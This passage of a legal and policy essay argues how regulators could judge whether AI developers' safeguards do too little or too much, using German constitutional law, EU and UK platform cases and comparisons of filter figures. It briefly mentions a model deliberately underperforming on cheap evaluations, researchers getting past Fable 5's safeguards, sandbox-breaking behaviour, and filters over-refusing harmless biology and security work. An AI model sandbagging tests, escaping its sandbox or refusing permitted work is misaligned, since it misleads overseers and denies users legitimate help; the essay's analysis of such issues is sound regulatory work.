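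On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a court rules on that claim, it may have to decide how much protection OpenAI should have had in place, a question that California's AI statute leaves to the developer.

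## Can a test for governments be applied to companies?

The ordinary proportionality test is meant to identify governments that do too much, whereas California is suing OpenAI for doing too little. This mismatch is the main obstacle to applying the test to AI developers.

A regulator can deal with this by reversing the test and checking for too little protection instead of too much burden. German judges have applied a reversed test to their parliament, and EU and British laws already require authorities to judge companies in much the same way.

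### Germany's ban on insufficient protection

German constitutional lawyers call the rule the *Untermaßverbot*, the ban on doing too little. The leading case is the Federal Constitutional Court's second abortion judgment of 28 May 1993 (BVerfG 1993). After reunification, parliament replaced the different abortion laws of East and West Germany with a single statute. It made an abortion by a doctor in the first twelve weeks "not illegal" if the woman had first received counselling. Bavaria and 249 members of parliament asked the Court whether this protected the unborn enough.

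The Court held that the constitution obliges the state to protect unborn life, including from other people. The duty was not absolute, because it had to be weighed against the woman's dignity, health and freedom to shape her own life. Parliament could choose the form of protection, but it had to be "appropriate and, as such, effective" and based on a careful analysis of the facts.

The judges let parliament rely on counselling instead of punishment early in pregnancy, partly because the criminal law had not stopped abortion from becoming common. But they struck down the clause that made these abortions lawful and found the counselling rules too weak. The Court imposed its own rules until parliament passed new ones, and these barred counselling centres from having a financial interest in abortions taking place.

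Many legal systems reject the premise that the state must protect an embryo against the pregnant woman. The test does not depend on that premise, and the Court has also considered the duty to protect in cases unrelated to abortion. In a 1987 decision about chemical weapons stored in West Germany, it seemed to say that it would step in only if the state's measures were entirely unsuitable or completely inadequate. In its 1993 judgment, the Court rejected that reading where human life is at stake.

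A token measure is therefore not enough, but the judges do not require the best possible one. They ask whether parliament's assessment was justifiable, and allow it more or less room depending on the subject, the importance of what is at stake and how well anyone can predict the effects. Experts disagreed about whether counselling would protect better than the old rules. The Court let parliament try it anyway, provided parliament monitored the results and improved the law if necessary. A regulator could accept an unproven AI safeguard on the same condition.

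The *Untermaßverbot* binds only the state, so nobody can use it to sue an AI developer. A regulator needs a statute that places the duty on companies, as Article 55 of the AI Act does by requiring them to mitigate systemic risks. The German case law can then help the regulator structure its questions.

### Each step in reverse

In the school street example, the complaint could instead come from parents. The council has put in speed bumps, which prevent two accidents in ten years. Closing the street for the hour around lessons would prevent four.

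| Step | A resident says the council did too much | Parents say the council did too little |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Is there a good reason to restrict cars? | From what danger must the council protect children? |
| Suitability | Does the measure help at all? | Does the measure really work on the drivers who cause accidents? |
| Necessity | Would a milder measure protect equally well? | Is there a feasible measure that would protect better? |
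| Balancing | Is the burden too heavy for the protection gained? | Is the burden of the better measure heavy enough to excuse leaving it out? |

The necessity step changes the most. In the ordinary test, the judge looks for a less burdensome way to provide the same level of protection. An exact reversal would keep the burden fixed and look for more protection. If moving the bumps nearer the gate would prevent a third accident at no extra cost, the council could not justify leaving them where they are.

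But the exact mirror image of the test would catch few inadequate measures, because better protection usually imposes a greater burden. Even a council that had put up only a warning sign would pass, provided nothing equally undemanding worked better. The judge therefore has to consider stronger but more burdensome measures, such as the one-hour closure. The search for the mildest effective means thus becomes a search for feasible stronger protection. The word "feasible" rules out impossible demands, like a filter that never makes a mistake. If the judge finds a stronger measure, they must still decide at the balancing step whether its extra burden excuses the council for not adopting it.

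The reversed test therefore depends more on balancing than the ordinary one does. Five judges could rule against the order on Bank Mellat without deciding how much weight to give nuclear risk. A regulator can rarely avoid that kind of judgment with an AI developer, because the developer could always take the stronger precaution of keeping the model off the market. If the regulator stopped at the necessity step, every model with any residual risk would fail.

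A more lenient measure sometimes protects people better than a harsher one. The German judges accepted counselling because threats of punishment had worked badly. Similarly, a filter that refuses half of all biology questions could drive users to a rival model with no filter, leaving people less safe than a more lenient filter would.

### Inadequate safeguards and an unlawful order

Whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is a separate question from whether a regulator's order to improve them is proportionate. A regulator can correctly judge the safeguards inadequate and still issue a disproportionate order to improve them.

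Suppose a regulator tests the company's virus filter with 100 rephrased dangerous questions and compares it with the alternatives. The figures are invented.

| Option | Dangerous questions stopped | Burden on users |
|---|---|---|
| Present filter | 40 | Hardly any harmless questions blocked |
| Better filter, already used by competitors | 95 | Some harmless biology questions blocked |
| Better filter, plus vetting for laboratory questions | 98 | The same, plus paperwork for researchers |
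| Refusing all biology questions | 95 | No help for anyone studying or working in biology |
| Withdrawing the model | 100 | No help for anyone with anything |

The regulator correctly finds the present filter inadequate, because competitors run a much stronger one and the extra burden is modest. It then orders the company to refuse every question about biology. This stops only 95 of the harmful questions, because some users disguise theirs as chemistry. A court would strike the order down at the necessity step, since the competitors' filter stops just as many and still gives students most of their answers. The company's own filter would still be inadequate, so the regulator should issue a narrower order rather than drop the matter.

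An order to withdraw the model would be harder to judge. No milder option stops all 100 questions, so the order passes the necessity step if the regulator is allowed to aim for complete protection. At the balancing step, the court would have to decide whether stopping the last few questions justifies taking the model away from everyone. It might if a single answer could start an epidemic, but not if the answers only repeated a textbook.

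A range of lawful outcomes lies between the two limits. In this example, it probably includes the better filter with or without vetting, and the developer may choose either. A regulator who prefers vetting cannot call the filter alone inadequate merely because vetting stops three more questions. If that were enough, the minimum would keep rising until the developer had no choice left.

Parliament has a choice within this range because it may aim for more than the minimum protection. Some German constitutional lawyers have argued that the range is empty, because the ordinary test allows only the least burdensome way of giving the required protection and the *Untermaßverbot* forbids giving any less, so only one measure can satisfy both. That would follow if the state had to aim for the minimum.

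A regulator enforcing a statute has less freedom than parliament. If the statute requires adequate safeguards and the company already has them, the regulator has no breach to correct. The safest order therefore sets how well the filter must perform and lets the company decide how to meet that standard.

### A data breach does not prove bad security

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies a standard of this kind to anyone who handles personal data. Article 32 requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to secure the data that take into account the state of the art, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of the risk. Article 32 is more informative than the AI Act's bare duty to mitigate because it mentions cost.

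The EU's Court of Justice explained how to apply Article 32 of the GDPR in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). A case note, *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), describes it as the first judgment specifically on the article's security requirements. In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency and that personal data had appeared on the internet. More than six million people were affected. One of them claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might use her data to blackmail or kidnap her. The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. The defendant was a public authority, but Article 32 applies equally to companies.

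The CJEU held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR sets up a system for managing risk, not eliminating it. It also lets organisations show that their measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if every breach proved they were not. By the same reasoning, one dangerous answer from an AI model would not show that the developer's filter was inadequate. It would be a good reason to test the filter, and a thousand would be strong evidence that it was inadequate.

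Under the CJEU's test, judges must first identify the risks, with their likelihood and severity, and then decide whether the measures were appropriate to them. The organisation has some discretion in choosing its measures, but judges must look beyond how it intended to meet its duty and examine what the measures were, how it applied them and what effect they had in practice. A California state official who checks a developer against its own published plan is doing roughly the part of this review that the CJEU considers insufficient on its own.

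Blaming the criminal who did the damage does not help the organisation much either. If its own breach of the security rules made the attack possible, it is liable unless it can prove that the breach did not cause the harm. This matters for AI because most of the feared misuse also involves a third party, the user, whom the developer will naturally want to blame.

### Who has to prove it

The CJEU sided with the Bulgarian claimant on the burden of proof, holding that an organisation sued for damages must prove that its security was appropriate. The Court relied mainly on the wording of the GDPR, which requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. It added that this rule encourages organisations to do everything they can to prevent breaches, and that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove the failings. The Court also held that an expert's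 report cannot automatically settle whether the security was appropriate.

The rule on who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose one laboratory finds that a developer's filter stops 95 of 100 dangerous questions, another finds that it stops 60, and nobody can explain the difference. The developer loses if it has to prove that the filter is adequate, but wins if the regulator has to prove that it is inadequate.

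C-340/21 does not decide who bears the burden of proof when the Commission acts against an AI developer. A company that follows neither the Code of Practice nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate that its alternative is adequate, a requirement that resembles the wording the CJEU relied on in that case. For fines, however, AI developers will surely ask for the same treatment as companies in EU competition law, where the Commission has to prove an infringement before it can punish one.

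A sensible approach would assign the burden of proof separately for each of the two judgments. The developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate, since it built them and has the test results. The regulator should have to show that its order is necessary, since it chose the order and someone else will have to bear the consequences. If the regulator also wants to impose a fine, it should have to prove the breach. These rules are compatible, although a developer might have to improve a filter even when the regulator could not have fined it for that filter.

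### What the Commission asks of online platforms

The closest parallel to the AI Act's safety duties is in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which also requires companies to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". These duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Article 35, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires mitigation measures to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and requires companies to consider how those measures affect fundamental rights. The article therefore addresses both measures that are too weak to be effective and measures that are too harsh on users.

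The European Commission has used the word "proportionate" to criticise companies for doing too little. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, sets out the Commission's provisional view that Meta lacked "proportionate, reasonable, and effective" measures against scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission then listed stronger measures that Meta could take, including verifying advertisers, making scams easier to report and exchanging warnings with banks. In doing so, it effectively applied the reversed necessity step, though it did not use that name. The Commission also complained that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. The German judges similarly expected parliament to monitor its law and improve it. Meta can still reply before the Commission decides.

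The Commission has gone further with AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace. In July 2026 it announced that the company had failed both to assess the risk of illegal products properly and to reduce it effectively (European Commission, 2026, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* links the case to Article 34, which covers risk assessment, and Article 35.

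*European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that AliExpress had a policy of penalising traders who sold illegal goods but enforced it poorly, so their shops stayed open. Traders could also get round its product checks by listing goods in the wrong category, much as a user might rephrase a question to get past an AI filter. AliExpress had overestimated its detection system and underestimated its moderators' workload. A regulator who had read only the company's policies would have missed most of these problems.

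AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and, according to Oelofse (2026) in *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*, plans to appeal. Lewis Silkin reports that the company argues the fine ignores improvements and voluntary commitments it had already made. A court could reduce the fine even if the company was in breach, because the size of the penalty and the adequacy of the safeguards are separate questions.

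The DSA lets the company propose a remedy first. AliExpress had to propose an action plan by 20 October, the Board then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission has a further month to decide. Companies may propose something vague. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025, and that the Commission later found they lacked measurable targets and outside checks. In October, the Commission accepted a somewhat firmer plan from Temu, another Chinese marketplace, after a €200 million fine. Temu promised "reliable metrics" and an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

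About three weeks after the plan was accepted, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* listed ineffective product checks, weak moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions.

These cases show that a regulator can judge the substance of a company's safeguards without a numerical limit, but they do not yet show that judges will agree with the Commission's method. An AI regulator would also have less evidence. Unsafe toys turn up in large numbers and inspectors can buy them, whereas the worst misuse of an AI model may happen once or never.

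### Proportionate measures in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to take "proportionate measures" against illegal content. Under the Act, what counts as proportionate depends particularly on the findings of the service's own risk assessment and the size and capacity of the company.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, applies this mostly through codes that sort services by risk and size in advance. One measure in its first codes, published in December 2024, is to compare uploaded images with a database of known child abuse images. Ofcom recommended it for every file-sharing service with a high risk of such images, however small. It recommended the measure for most other high-risk services only if they had more than 700,000 monthly UK users. The law treats a company that follows the relevant code as complying. A company may use other measures instead, but must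 record how they meet its duty.

Sorting companies in advance means Ofcom doesn't have to weigh every case separately, and a small forum can look up what it has to do. But Ofcom still had to weigh what was proportionate when it chose a threshold of 700,000 rather than 70,000.

Company size would be a poor guide to how strict the safety measures for frontier models should be. A small forum usually exposes few people to harmful content, so it makes sense to require less of it. But a small AI developer can release a model as dangerous as one from a large developer, and one user may be enough to cause a disaster. A small developer's limited budget might justify simpler paperwork, but not a weaker filter.

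The British Act also separates the judgment about a company's measures from the judgment about the regulator's order. Ofcom can order a service to use approved technology to find terrorist or child abuse content, but only if Ofcom considers the order "necessary and proportionate". A weakness in the company's measures therefore does not justify an order by itself.

### Do companies owe anyone a justification?

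A developer might object that this test treats it like a government. In a free society, people may do whatever the law does not forbid without explaining themselves, and a carmaker does not have to prove that a new sports car is needed. The state has to justify its restrictions because it can enforce them with police and because citizens cannot easily switch to another state. A company has no such power.

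Companies have no general duty to show that their conduct is proportionate, and a regulator who demanded this without a statute would be inventing the duty. The GDPR, the DSA and the Online Safety Act each impose narrower duties, requiring companies to protect people against certain risks and explain how they do so. An AI developer under a similar law would have to justify its virus filter but not its decision to go into the chatbot business.

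A state owes an explanation to people it burdens without their agreement, and part of the reason for that duty also applies to developers. A developer whose model helps a stranger make a virus has exposed people to a danger they never agreed to and cannot escape by choosing another supplier. Negligence law has long required private people to take reasonable care in such situations.

A better version of the objection is that companies don't get fair warning. They have a right to conduct business under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and a duty as vague as "assess and mitigate" makes it hard for them to know what is lawful before they are fined. According to Lewis Silkin, the Commission gave AliExpress some credit for the novelty of the DSA when it set the fine. An AI regulator could do better by first explaining what it expects and ordering improvements, then fining only companies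 that ignore the order or clearly should have known better.

The objection is strongest when a developer's safety measures are excessive. A virologist whose harmless question gets no answer can usually move to a competitor, and generally has no right to an answer from a private company. Article 93 of the AI Act does not let the Commission make a developer loosen a filter. The Commission can consider the virologist's lost work when it decides how much protection to demand, and a court can consider it when reviewing the order. Neither can do much if the developer chooses an excessive filter on its own.

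## How would each step apply to an AI model?

A regulator can apply the courts' steps to AI by comparing options on how well each one works and how much it burdens people. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) develops this method for evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Some of its authors work at the AI Office, which held the workshops behind the article, and others at organisations such as RAND and METR. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the article does not commit the Office to anything.

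They ask how much testing a regulator may demand. This is the traditional use of a proportionality test, because the state makes the demand and the developer bears the burden. The same method can also help a regulator judge safeguards, if the regulator compares how much protection they give instead of how much information a test provides.

### Which tests may a regulator demand?

To be suitable, an evaluation must provide at least a minimum of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria:

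- It should be realistic. A hacking test, for instance, should include the noisy inputs and incomplete information that a real attacker would face.
- It should be sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance. If every model gets full marks, or none gets any, the scores reveal little.
- It should be specific to the risk. A general biology quiz reveals less about the danger of biological weapons than a test of the steps an attacker would need help with.
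- It should be rigorous, which means that it measures the right thing and gives consistent results.

An evaluation can meet each of these to varying degrees. The paper does not set a pass mark and leaves regulators to decide case by case, with advice from scientists.

An evaluation passes the necessity step if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes the computing, time and staff needed to develop and run the test, as well as intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model or interruptions to the service. If a test through the ordinary customer interface reveals as much as one that needs the model's weights, the regulator cannot demand the weights.

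At the balancing step, the regulator asks whether the information from an individual evaluation justifies the burden of running it. If the burden is clearly out of proportion, a cheaper test that reveals less may be more appropriate. Under the paper's approach, the regulator would consider how likely and severe the harm is, how confident anyone can be in that estimate, how large the developer is, and how far its constraints are "self-inflicted". For example, a developer has weak grounds for objecting that a two-week test would delay a launch if it chose and announced the launch date itself.

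### The burden–effectiveness frontier

Mougan and colleagues draw the steps as a chart, with burden on one axis and effectiveness on the other. Each evaluation is a point. A testing method forms a curve, because evaluators can run the same method with more tasks or better tools, which increases the burden and usually reveals more.

The points that pass the suitability and necessity steps form the burden–effectiveness frontier, as the speed bumps and the one-hour closure did on the school street. Balancing means choosing a point on that frontier.

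At the necessity step, a developer can object to a test that lies off the frontier because a cheaper test would give the regulator the same information. This objection holds even if the risk is grave. It fails against a test on the frontier, because any cheaper test would reveal less.

The authors suggest tiered testing to choose a point. Evaluators start with a quick test, such as multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails an easy version of the task, it is unlikely to manage the real one, and testing can stop. If the model does well or the result is unclear, they move on to longer and more realistic tasks until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The authors argue that this is also consistent with the precautionary principle, since testing continues while serious doubt remains.

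Tiering spares developers of harmless models most of the expense, but it works only if the first test brings out the model's full ability. If evaluators word the questions badly, or the model deliberately underperforms, a dangerous model could score low on the cheap test and never be given the expensive one.

### Three tests of hacking ability

The article's case study is about someone who uses a model to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. The article compares three existing methods.

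| Method | What the model has to do | What evaluators learn | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Find and exploit planted flaws after being shown the code that contains them | Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger | Low |
| BountyBench | Carry out a wider range of tasks, in conditions closer to those of security experts | At which stage of an attack the model fails | Several systems to set up, and more computing |
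| CyberGym | Work on a larger and more varied set of vulnerabilities | A more realistic and statistically stronger estimate | Apparently the highest |

All three methods are suitable for this narrow purpose, although none covers every kind of cyberattack. The necessity step doesn't rule out any of them either, because each can reach some level of effectiveness that the others can't reach as cheaply. The choice therefore depends entirely on balancing. The paper suggests that a regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and move to BountyBench or CyberGym if signs of higher risk appear.

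The case study includes no costs or scores. It bases its rankings on descriptions of the methods, so a developer who disputed that CyberGym reveals more than BountyBench would have no measurements to challenge. The first tier may also be of little use for the strongest models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's Claude Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Such a model would almost certainly pass a test that shows it where to look, so the regulator would have to go straight to the expensive tests.

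Mougan and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. Nobody has established how much information an evaluation must provide to be suitable. Researchers have no agreed method for deciding when two evaluations are "equally effective", because one may reveal more about one part of a risk and less about another. They also need ways to make evaluations cheaper and less intrusive, and to weigh what evaluations reveal against what they cost. Where the evidence doesn't settle a question, Mougan and colleagues say, the regulator has to make a "normative judgment".

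They also address only evaluations. Testing with CyberGym might show that a model can hack into a bank, but the regulator would still not know whether the developer's filter was good enough. A report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre goes a little further and proposes that regulators consider a model's dangerous capabilities together with its results on safety benchmarks. Regulators would then know more about how the model behaves, but to choose between safeguards they would also need to measure what each one costs.

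### Four safeguards compared

Suppose a company is considering four safeguards against people who want help making dangerous viruses. The regulator tests each one on 100 serious misuse attempts and a large sample of legitimate requests. It has decided that a safeguard must stop at least 70 of the attempts. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | Misuse attempts stopped | Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Result |
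|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1% | Fails suitability |
| B | 90 | 3% | Goes to balancing |
| C | 85 | 10% | Fails necessity |
| D | 94 | 6% | Goes to balancing |

Option A would pass a court's ordinary suitability step, but it falls below the floor of 70, which is meant to catch measures that protect too little. The right floor depends on the harm. A floor of 70 might be too strict for spam and far too lenient for viruses that could cause a pandemic.

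Option C fails because B stops more misuse and blocks fewer legitimate requests. C is worse than B no matter how much viruses matter relative to blocked students. This is the easiest kind of decision for a regulator, and it requires only measurements.

B and D are both on the frontier. Suppose the model receives a million legitimate requests and 100 serious misuse attempts a week. Moving from B to D would stop four more attempts and block 30,000 more legitimate requests, or 7,500 for each extra attempt stopped. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm one successful attempt could do. Formal weighing methods try to make that comparison less arbitrary.

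Developers face choices like this in practice. Anthropic reports that, in a set of cybersecurity-related coding tests, its Sonnet 5 model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

### When are two safeguards equally effective?

Now suppose the measurements have an error of 5 points. B stopped 90 attempts and D stopped 94, so the difference may be due to chance. If the regulator treats them as equally effective, D fails the necessity test because it blocks twice as many legitimate requests. The regulator could then no longer order the company to adopt D, even though neither safeguard has changed.

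The margin of error depends largely on the number of attempts in the test. If the regulator tried each option on its own random sample of 100 attempts, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference between B and D would be about 7.5 points. With 1,000 attempts each, it would be about 2.4 points, and the regulator would probably detect a real four-point difference. A developer who wanted the cheaper option would therefore have a reason to prefer a small test.

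Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Medical researchers testing whether a new drug is no worse than an old one therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then recruit enough patients to detect it. An AI regulator could do the same. If it decided that letting through two more attempts in every hundred would be unacceptable, a test with a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points could not establish that B was as good as D.

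*BioFirewall* (2026) provides a real example of results that are hard to tell apart. When screening biological sequences for danger, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences. The margins of error for the toxins overlap considerably (74% to 88% for Sonnet and 64% to 85% for Opus). If the two models' refusals count as equally effective, Sonnet's fail the necessity step. If Sonnet's lead on toxins is real, it comes with 31 more refusals for every 100 harmless sequences, which would be hard to defend at the balancing step. The paper also notes that a refusal does not show that the model recognised a danger, so refusals are only a rough measure of protection.

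Many filters have an adjustable threshold, so a single filter can produce a frontier. *Conf-Guard* (2026) tested one such filter against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into getting past its safeguards. The results below come from one set of tests, in which the filter read both the user's messages and the model's answers.

| Harmless requests refused | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
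| 5% | 37% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 15% | 43% |

Raising the refusal rate from 1% to 5% clearly improves protection. Doubling it to 10% stops about one more attack in a hundred, which is well within the attack results' margins of error of about 8 to 10 percentage points. A regulator could reasonably call that gain negligible and reject the 10% setting as unnecessary.

To put this filter on the same chart as another company's, the regulator would have to test both on the same attacks. Attacks in one study may be much harder to stop than those in another, so a filter that stops 95% of easy attacks may be worse than one that stops 40% of hard ones.

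### What real safeguards cost

The drawbacks of a filter can shrink quickly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two generations of a system that scans conversations mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it needed 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the second generation, acknowledges that these drawbacks "limited the deployment viability" of the first. The second generation adds about 1% to computing and refuses about 0.05% of harmless requests.

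Anthropic also found the newer system harder to break. Because the newer system protects better and is less burdensome on both counts, the older one would now fail the necessity step. The older system could have passed a year earlier, when no better one existed, so a regulator's finding that a safeguard is necessary can quickly go out of date.

Safeguards on Anthropic's strongest public models block far more. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only approved organisations can use Mythos. When someone asks Fable for help in a restricted area, the system passes the request to a weaker model. This is milder than refusal because the user still gets an answer.

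Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked in this way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, reported that a more precise filter had reduced these fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the cybersecurity filters in its coding tool intervened about 60% less often per session. Most recently, Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally strong.

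These reductions show progress, but a regulator would need the underlying rates. A filter that blocks 85% fewer harmless requests could still block many if the earlier version blocked nearly all of them. The regulator would also need to know how much misuse each version stops, measured on the same attempts.

Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, because dangerous ones can look very similar. It calls this a safety margin. Anthropic says it chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. A regulator should therefore not assume that better engineering could prevent every wrongly blocked request without reducing protection.

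One of Fable 5's filters shows how a safeguard might pass the necessity step but be hard to justify at the balancing step. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. It then trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

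According to Anthropic, the technique only let Fable do things that weaker, widely available models could also do. If so, the filter now interrupts programmers more often while providing very little protection. It also helped bring the model back, which greatly benefited users, but it did so by satisfying the government rather than by stopping attackers. The episode also shows why a regulator has to define a "serious" misuse attempt before counting how many a safeguard stops.

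### Compared with what?

The burden of Fable's filters looks much lighter if the alternative is no Fable at all rather than an unrestricted Fable. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if 5% of use falls back to the weaker Opus model, the practical alternative is using Opus 100% of the time. Anthropic similarly defends its biology filter on the grounds that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology.

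This argument is good if the precise filter was unavailable in June, because only feasible alternatives count. But Anthropic chose the launch date, and it wrote and trained the better filter within a couple of months of launch, so Mougan and colleagues' point about self-inflicted constraints applies. A regulator could fairly ask why Anthropic did not start that work earlier, and could accept the broad filter for a limited time while Anthropic finished a better one.

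### Who bears the cost

The developer pays the computing costs first but can pass them on to customers. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). If the price rose in line with computing, a filter with the first generation's 23.7% overhead would add more than $9 to that price, while one with a 1% overhead would add 40 cents. All customers would share the cost in either case.

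Wrongly blocked requests affect a much smaller group. CSO, a security publication, reported at launch that by Anthropic's count, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback to a weaker model. It also reported that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found his routine defensive work being sent to that model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. A security analyst could therefore choose the more expensive model and be unable to use it for much of their work.

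Similarly, professional biologists still could not use Fable for research, because Anthropic's August update left virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked.

A regulator therefore learns very little about the burden from an average. In the invented example, B blocks 3% of legitimate requests. That might mean everyone occasionally has to rephrase a question, or 3% of users can never get their work done. The second is usually worse, because people can work around an occasional refusal. A regulator should ask for separate figures for the groups most likely to be affected, such as biology students, doctors and security staff. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, measured how often Fable 5's filter blocked harmless academic questions in different subjects. Its rates describe the filter only as it was when tested, because Anthropic can adjust the filter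 without changing the model.

The safeguards also make the model less useful to programmers outside the security field. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, while the same model scored 60.9% as Mythos 5.1. When Fable's filters intervened on a cybersecurity task, a weaker model finished it. Some of that lost performance would not appear in a count of refusals, because the user received a worse answer instead of a refusal.

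Vetting can reduce a filter's burden on the people it affects most. Anthropic's verification programmes give approved biologists and security workers access to Mythos with looser safeguards. When Fable 5.1 came out, however, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a virologist in Lyon bore the filter's full burden while a colleague in Boston might have avoided it by applying for access. Mythos 5.2's programmes have since expanded, but vetting will always favour people with an employer who can vouch for them.

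To make monitoring intrude less on users' privacy, Anthropic has developed a system that keeps the records in the business customer's own cloud storage and normally leaves any human review to the customer. If this system detects misuse as well as one that keeps the records at Anthropic, it is preferable for those customers under the necessity step. However, the customer has to do some of the reviewing and may be reluctant to report its own staff.

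### Safeguards in combination

Developers use several safeguards at once, and the value of one depends on the others. Suppose an attacker tries up to ten times, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success. The attacker has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once against option B, which stops 90% of attempts, and about a 46% chance against option D, the stronger filter. If the company combines B with a rule that closes an account after three blocked attempts, the attacker's chance falls to about 27%, which is lower than with D alone.

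That result assumes the attacker cannot open another account, so the rule may only work together with identity checks. The rule would also shut out a virologist whose questions the filter repeatedly flags by mistake, which shows that the burdens of safeguards can combine, as their benefits do.

Adding a second filter to B is harder to assess. Suppose the second filter stops 80 of the 100 misuse attempts on its own. If its mistakes are unrelated to B's, it will catch eight of the ten attempts that B misses, and the pair will stop 98. If it catches only attempts that B already stops, the pair will still stop 90, and the second filter adds burden but no protection. Testing the filters separately cannot distinguish these cases.

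A safeguard that fails on its own can also be useful in combination with another. Option C failed the necessity test because it blocked 10% of legitimate requests. Suppose the company instead uses C to flag suspicious requests, and a slower, more careful filter decides which of those to block. If the second filter stops 98% of the misuse and blocks 3% of the legitimate requests that reach it, the pair will stop 83 of the 100 attempts and block 0.3% of all legitimate requests. The pair stops less misuse than B but blocks a tenth as many legitimate requests, so it belongs on the frontier.

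Anthropic's second-generation filter works on the same principle. Its first stage uses little compute to monitor signals inside the model as it processes a conversation, and sends only suspicious conversations to a more powerful second stage. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users because it does not refuse requests. OwnYourAI, a commercial site, reproduces the technical paper's comparison of four systems, which lists the previous generation's refusal rate as 0.073%, below the 0.38% Anthropic first reported.

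| System | Computing needed (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads questions and answers together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The single filter fails the necessity test because the two-stage system does at least as well on every measure. The choice between the last two systems is less clear, because the final one needs about an eighth of the computing but refuses 140 more requests per million. If they protect equally well, choosing the final system saves the developer money but slightly increases the burden on users, so deciding which system is less burdensome already involves some balancing.

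The final system's apparent advantage in protection rests on very little evidence, because its testers found only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. The 95% range for the true rate runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is higher than the figure for the previous generation. Even a very large test can therefore leave a regulator unsure which of two good safeguards is better.

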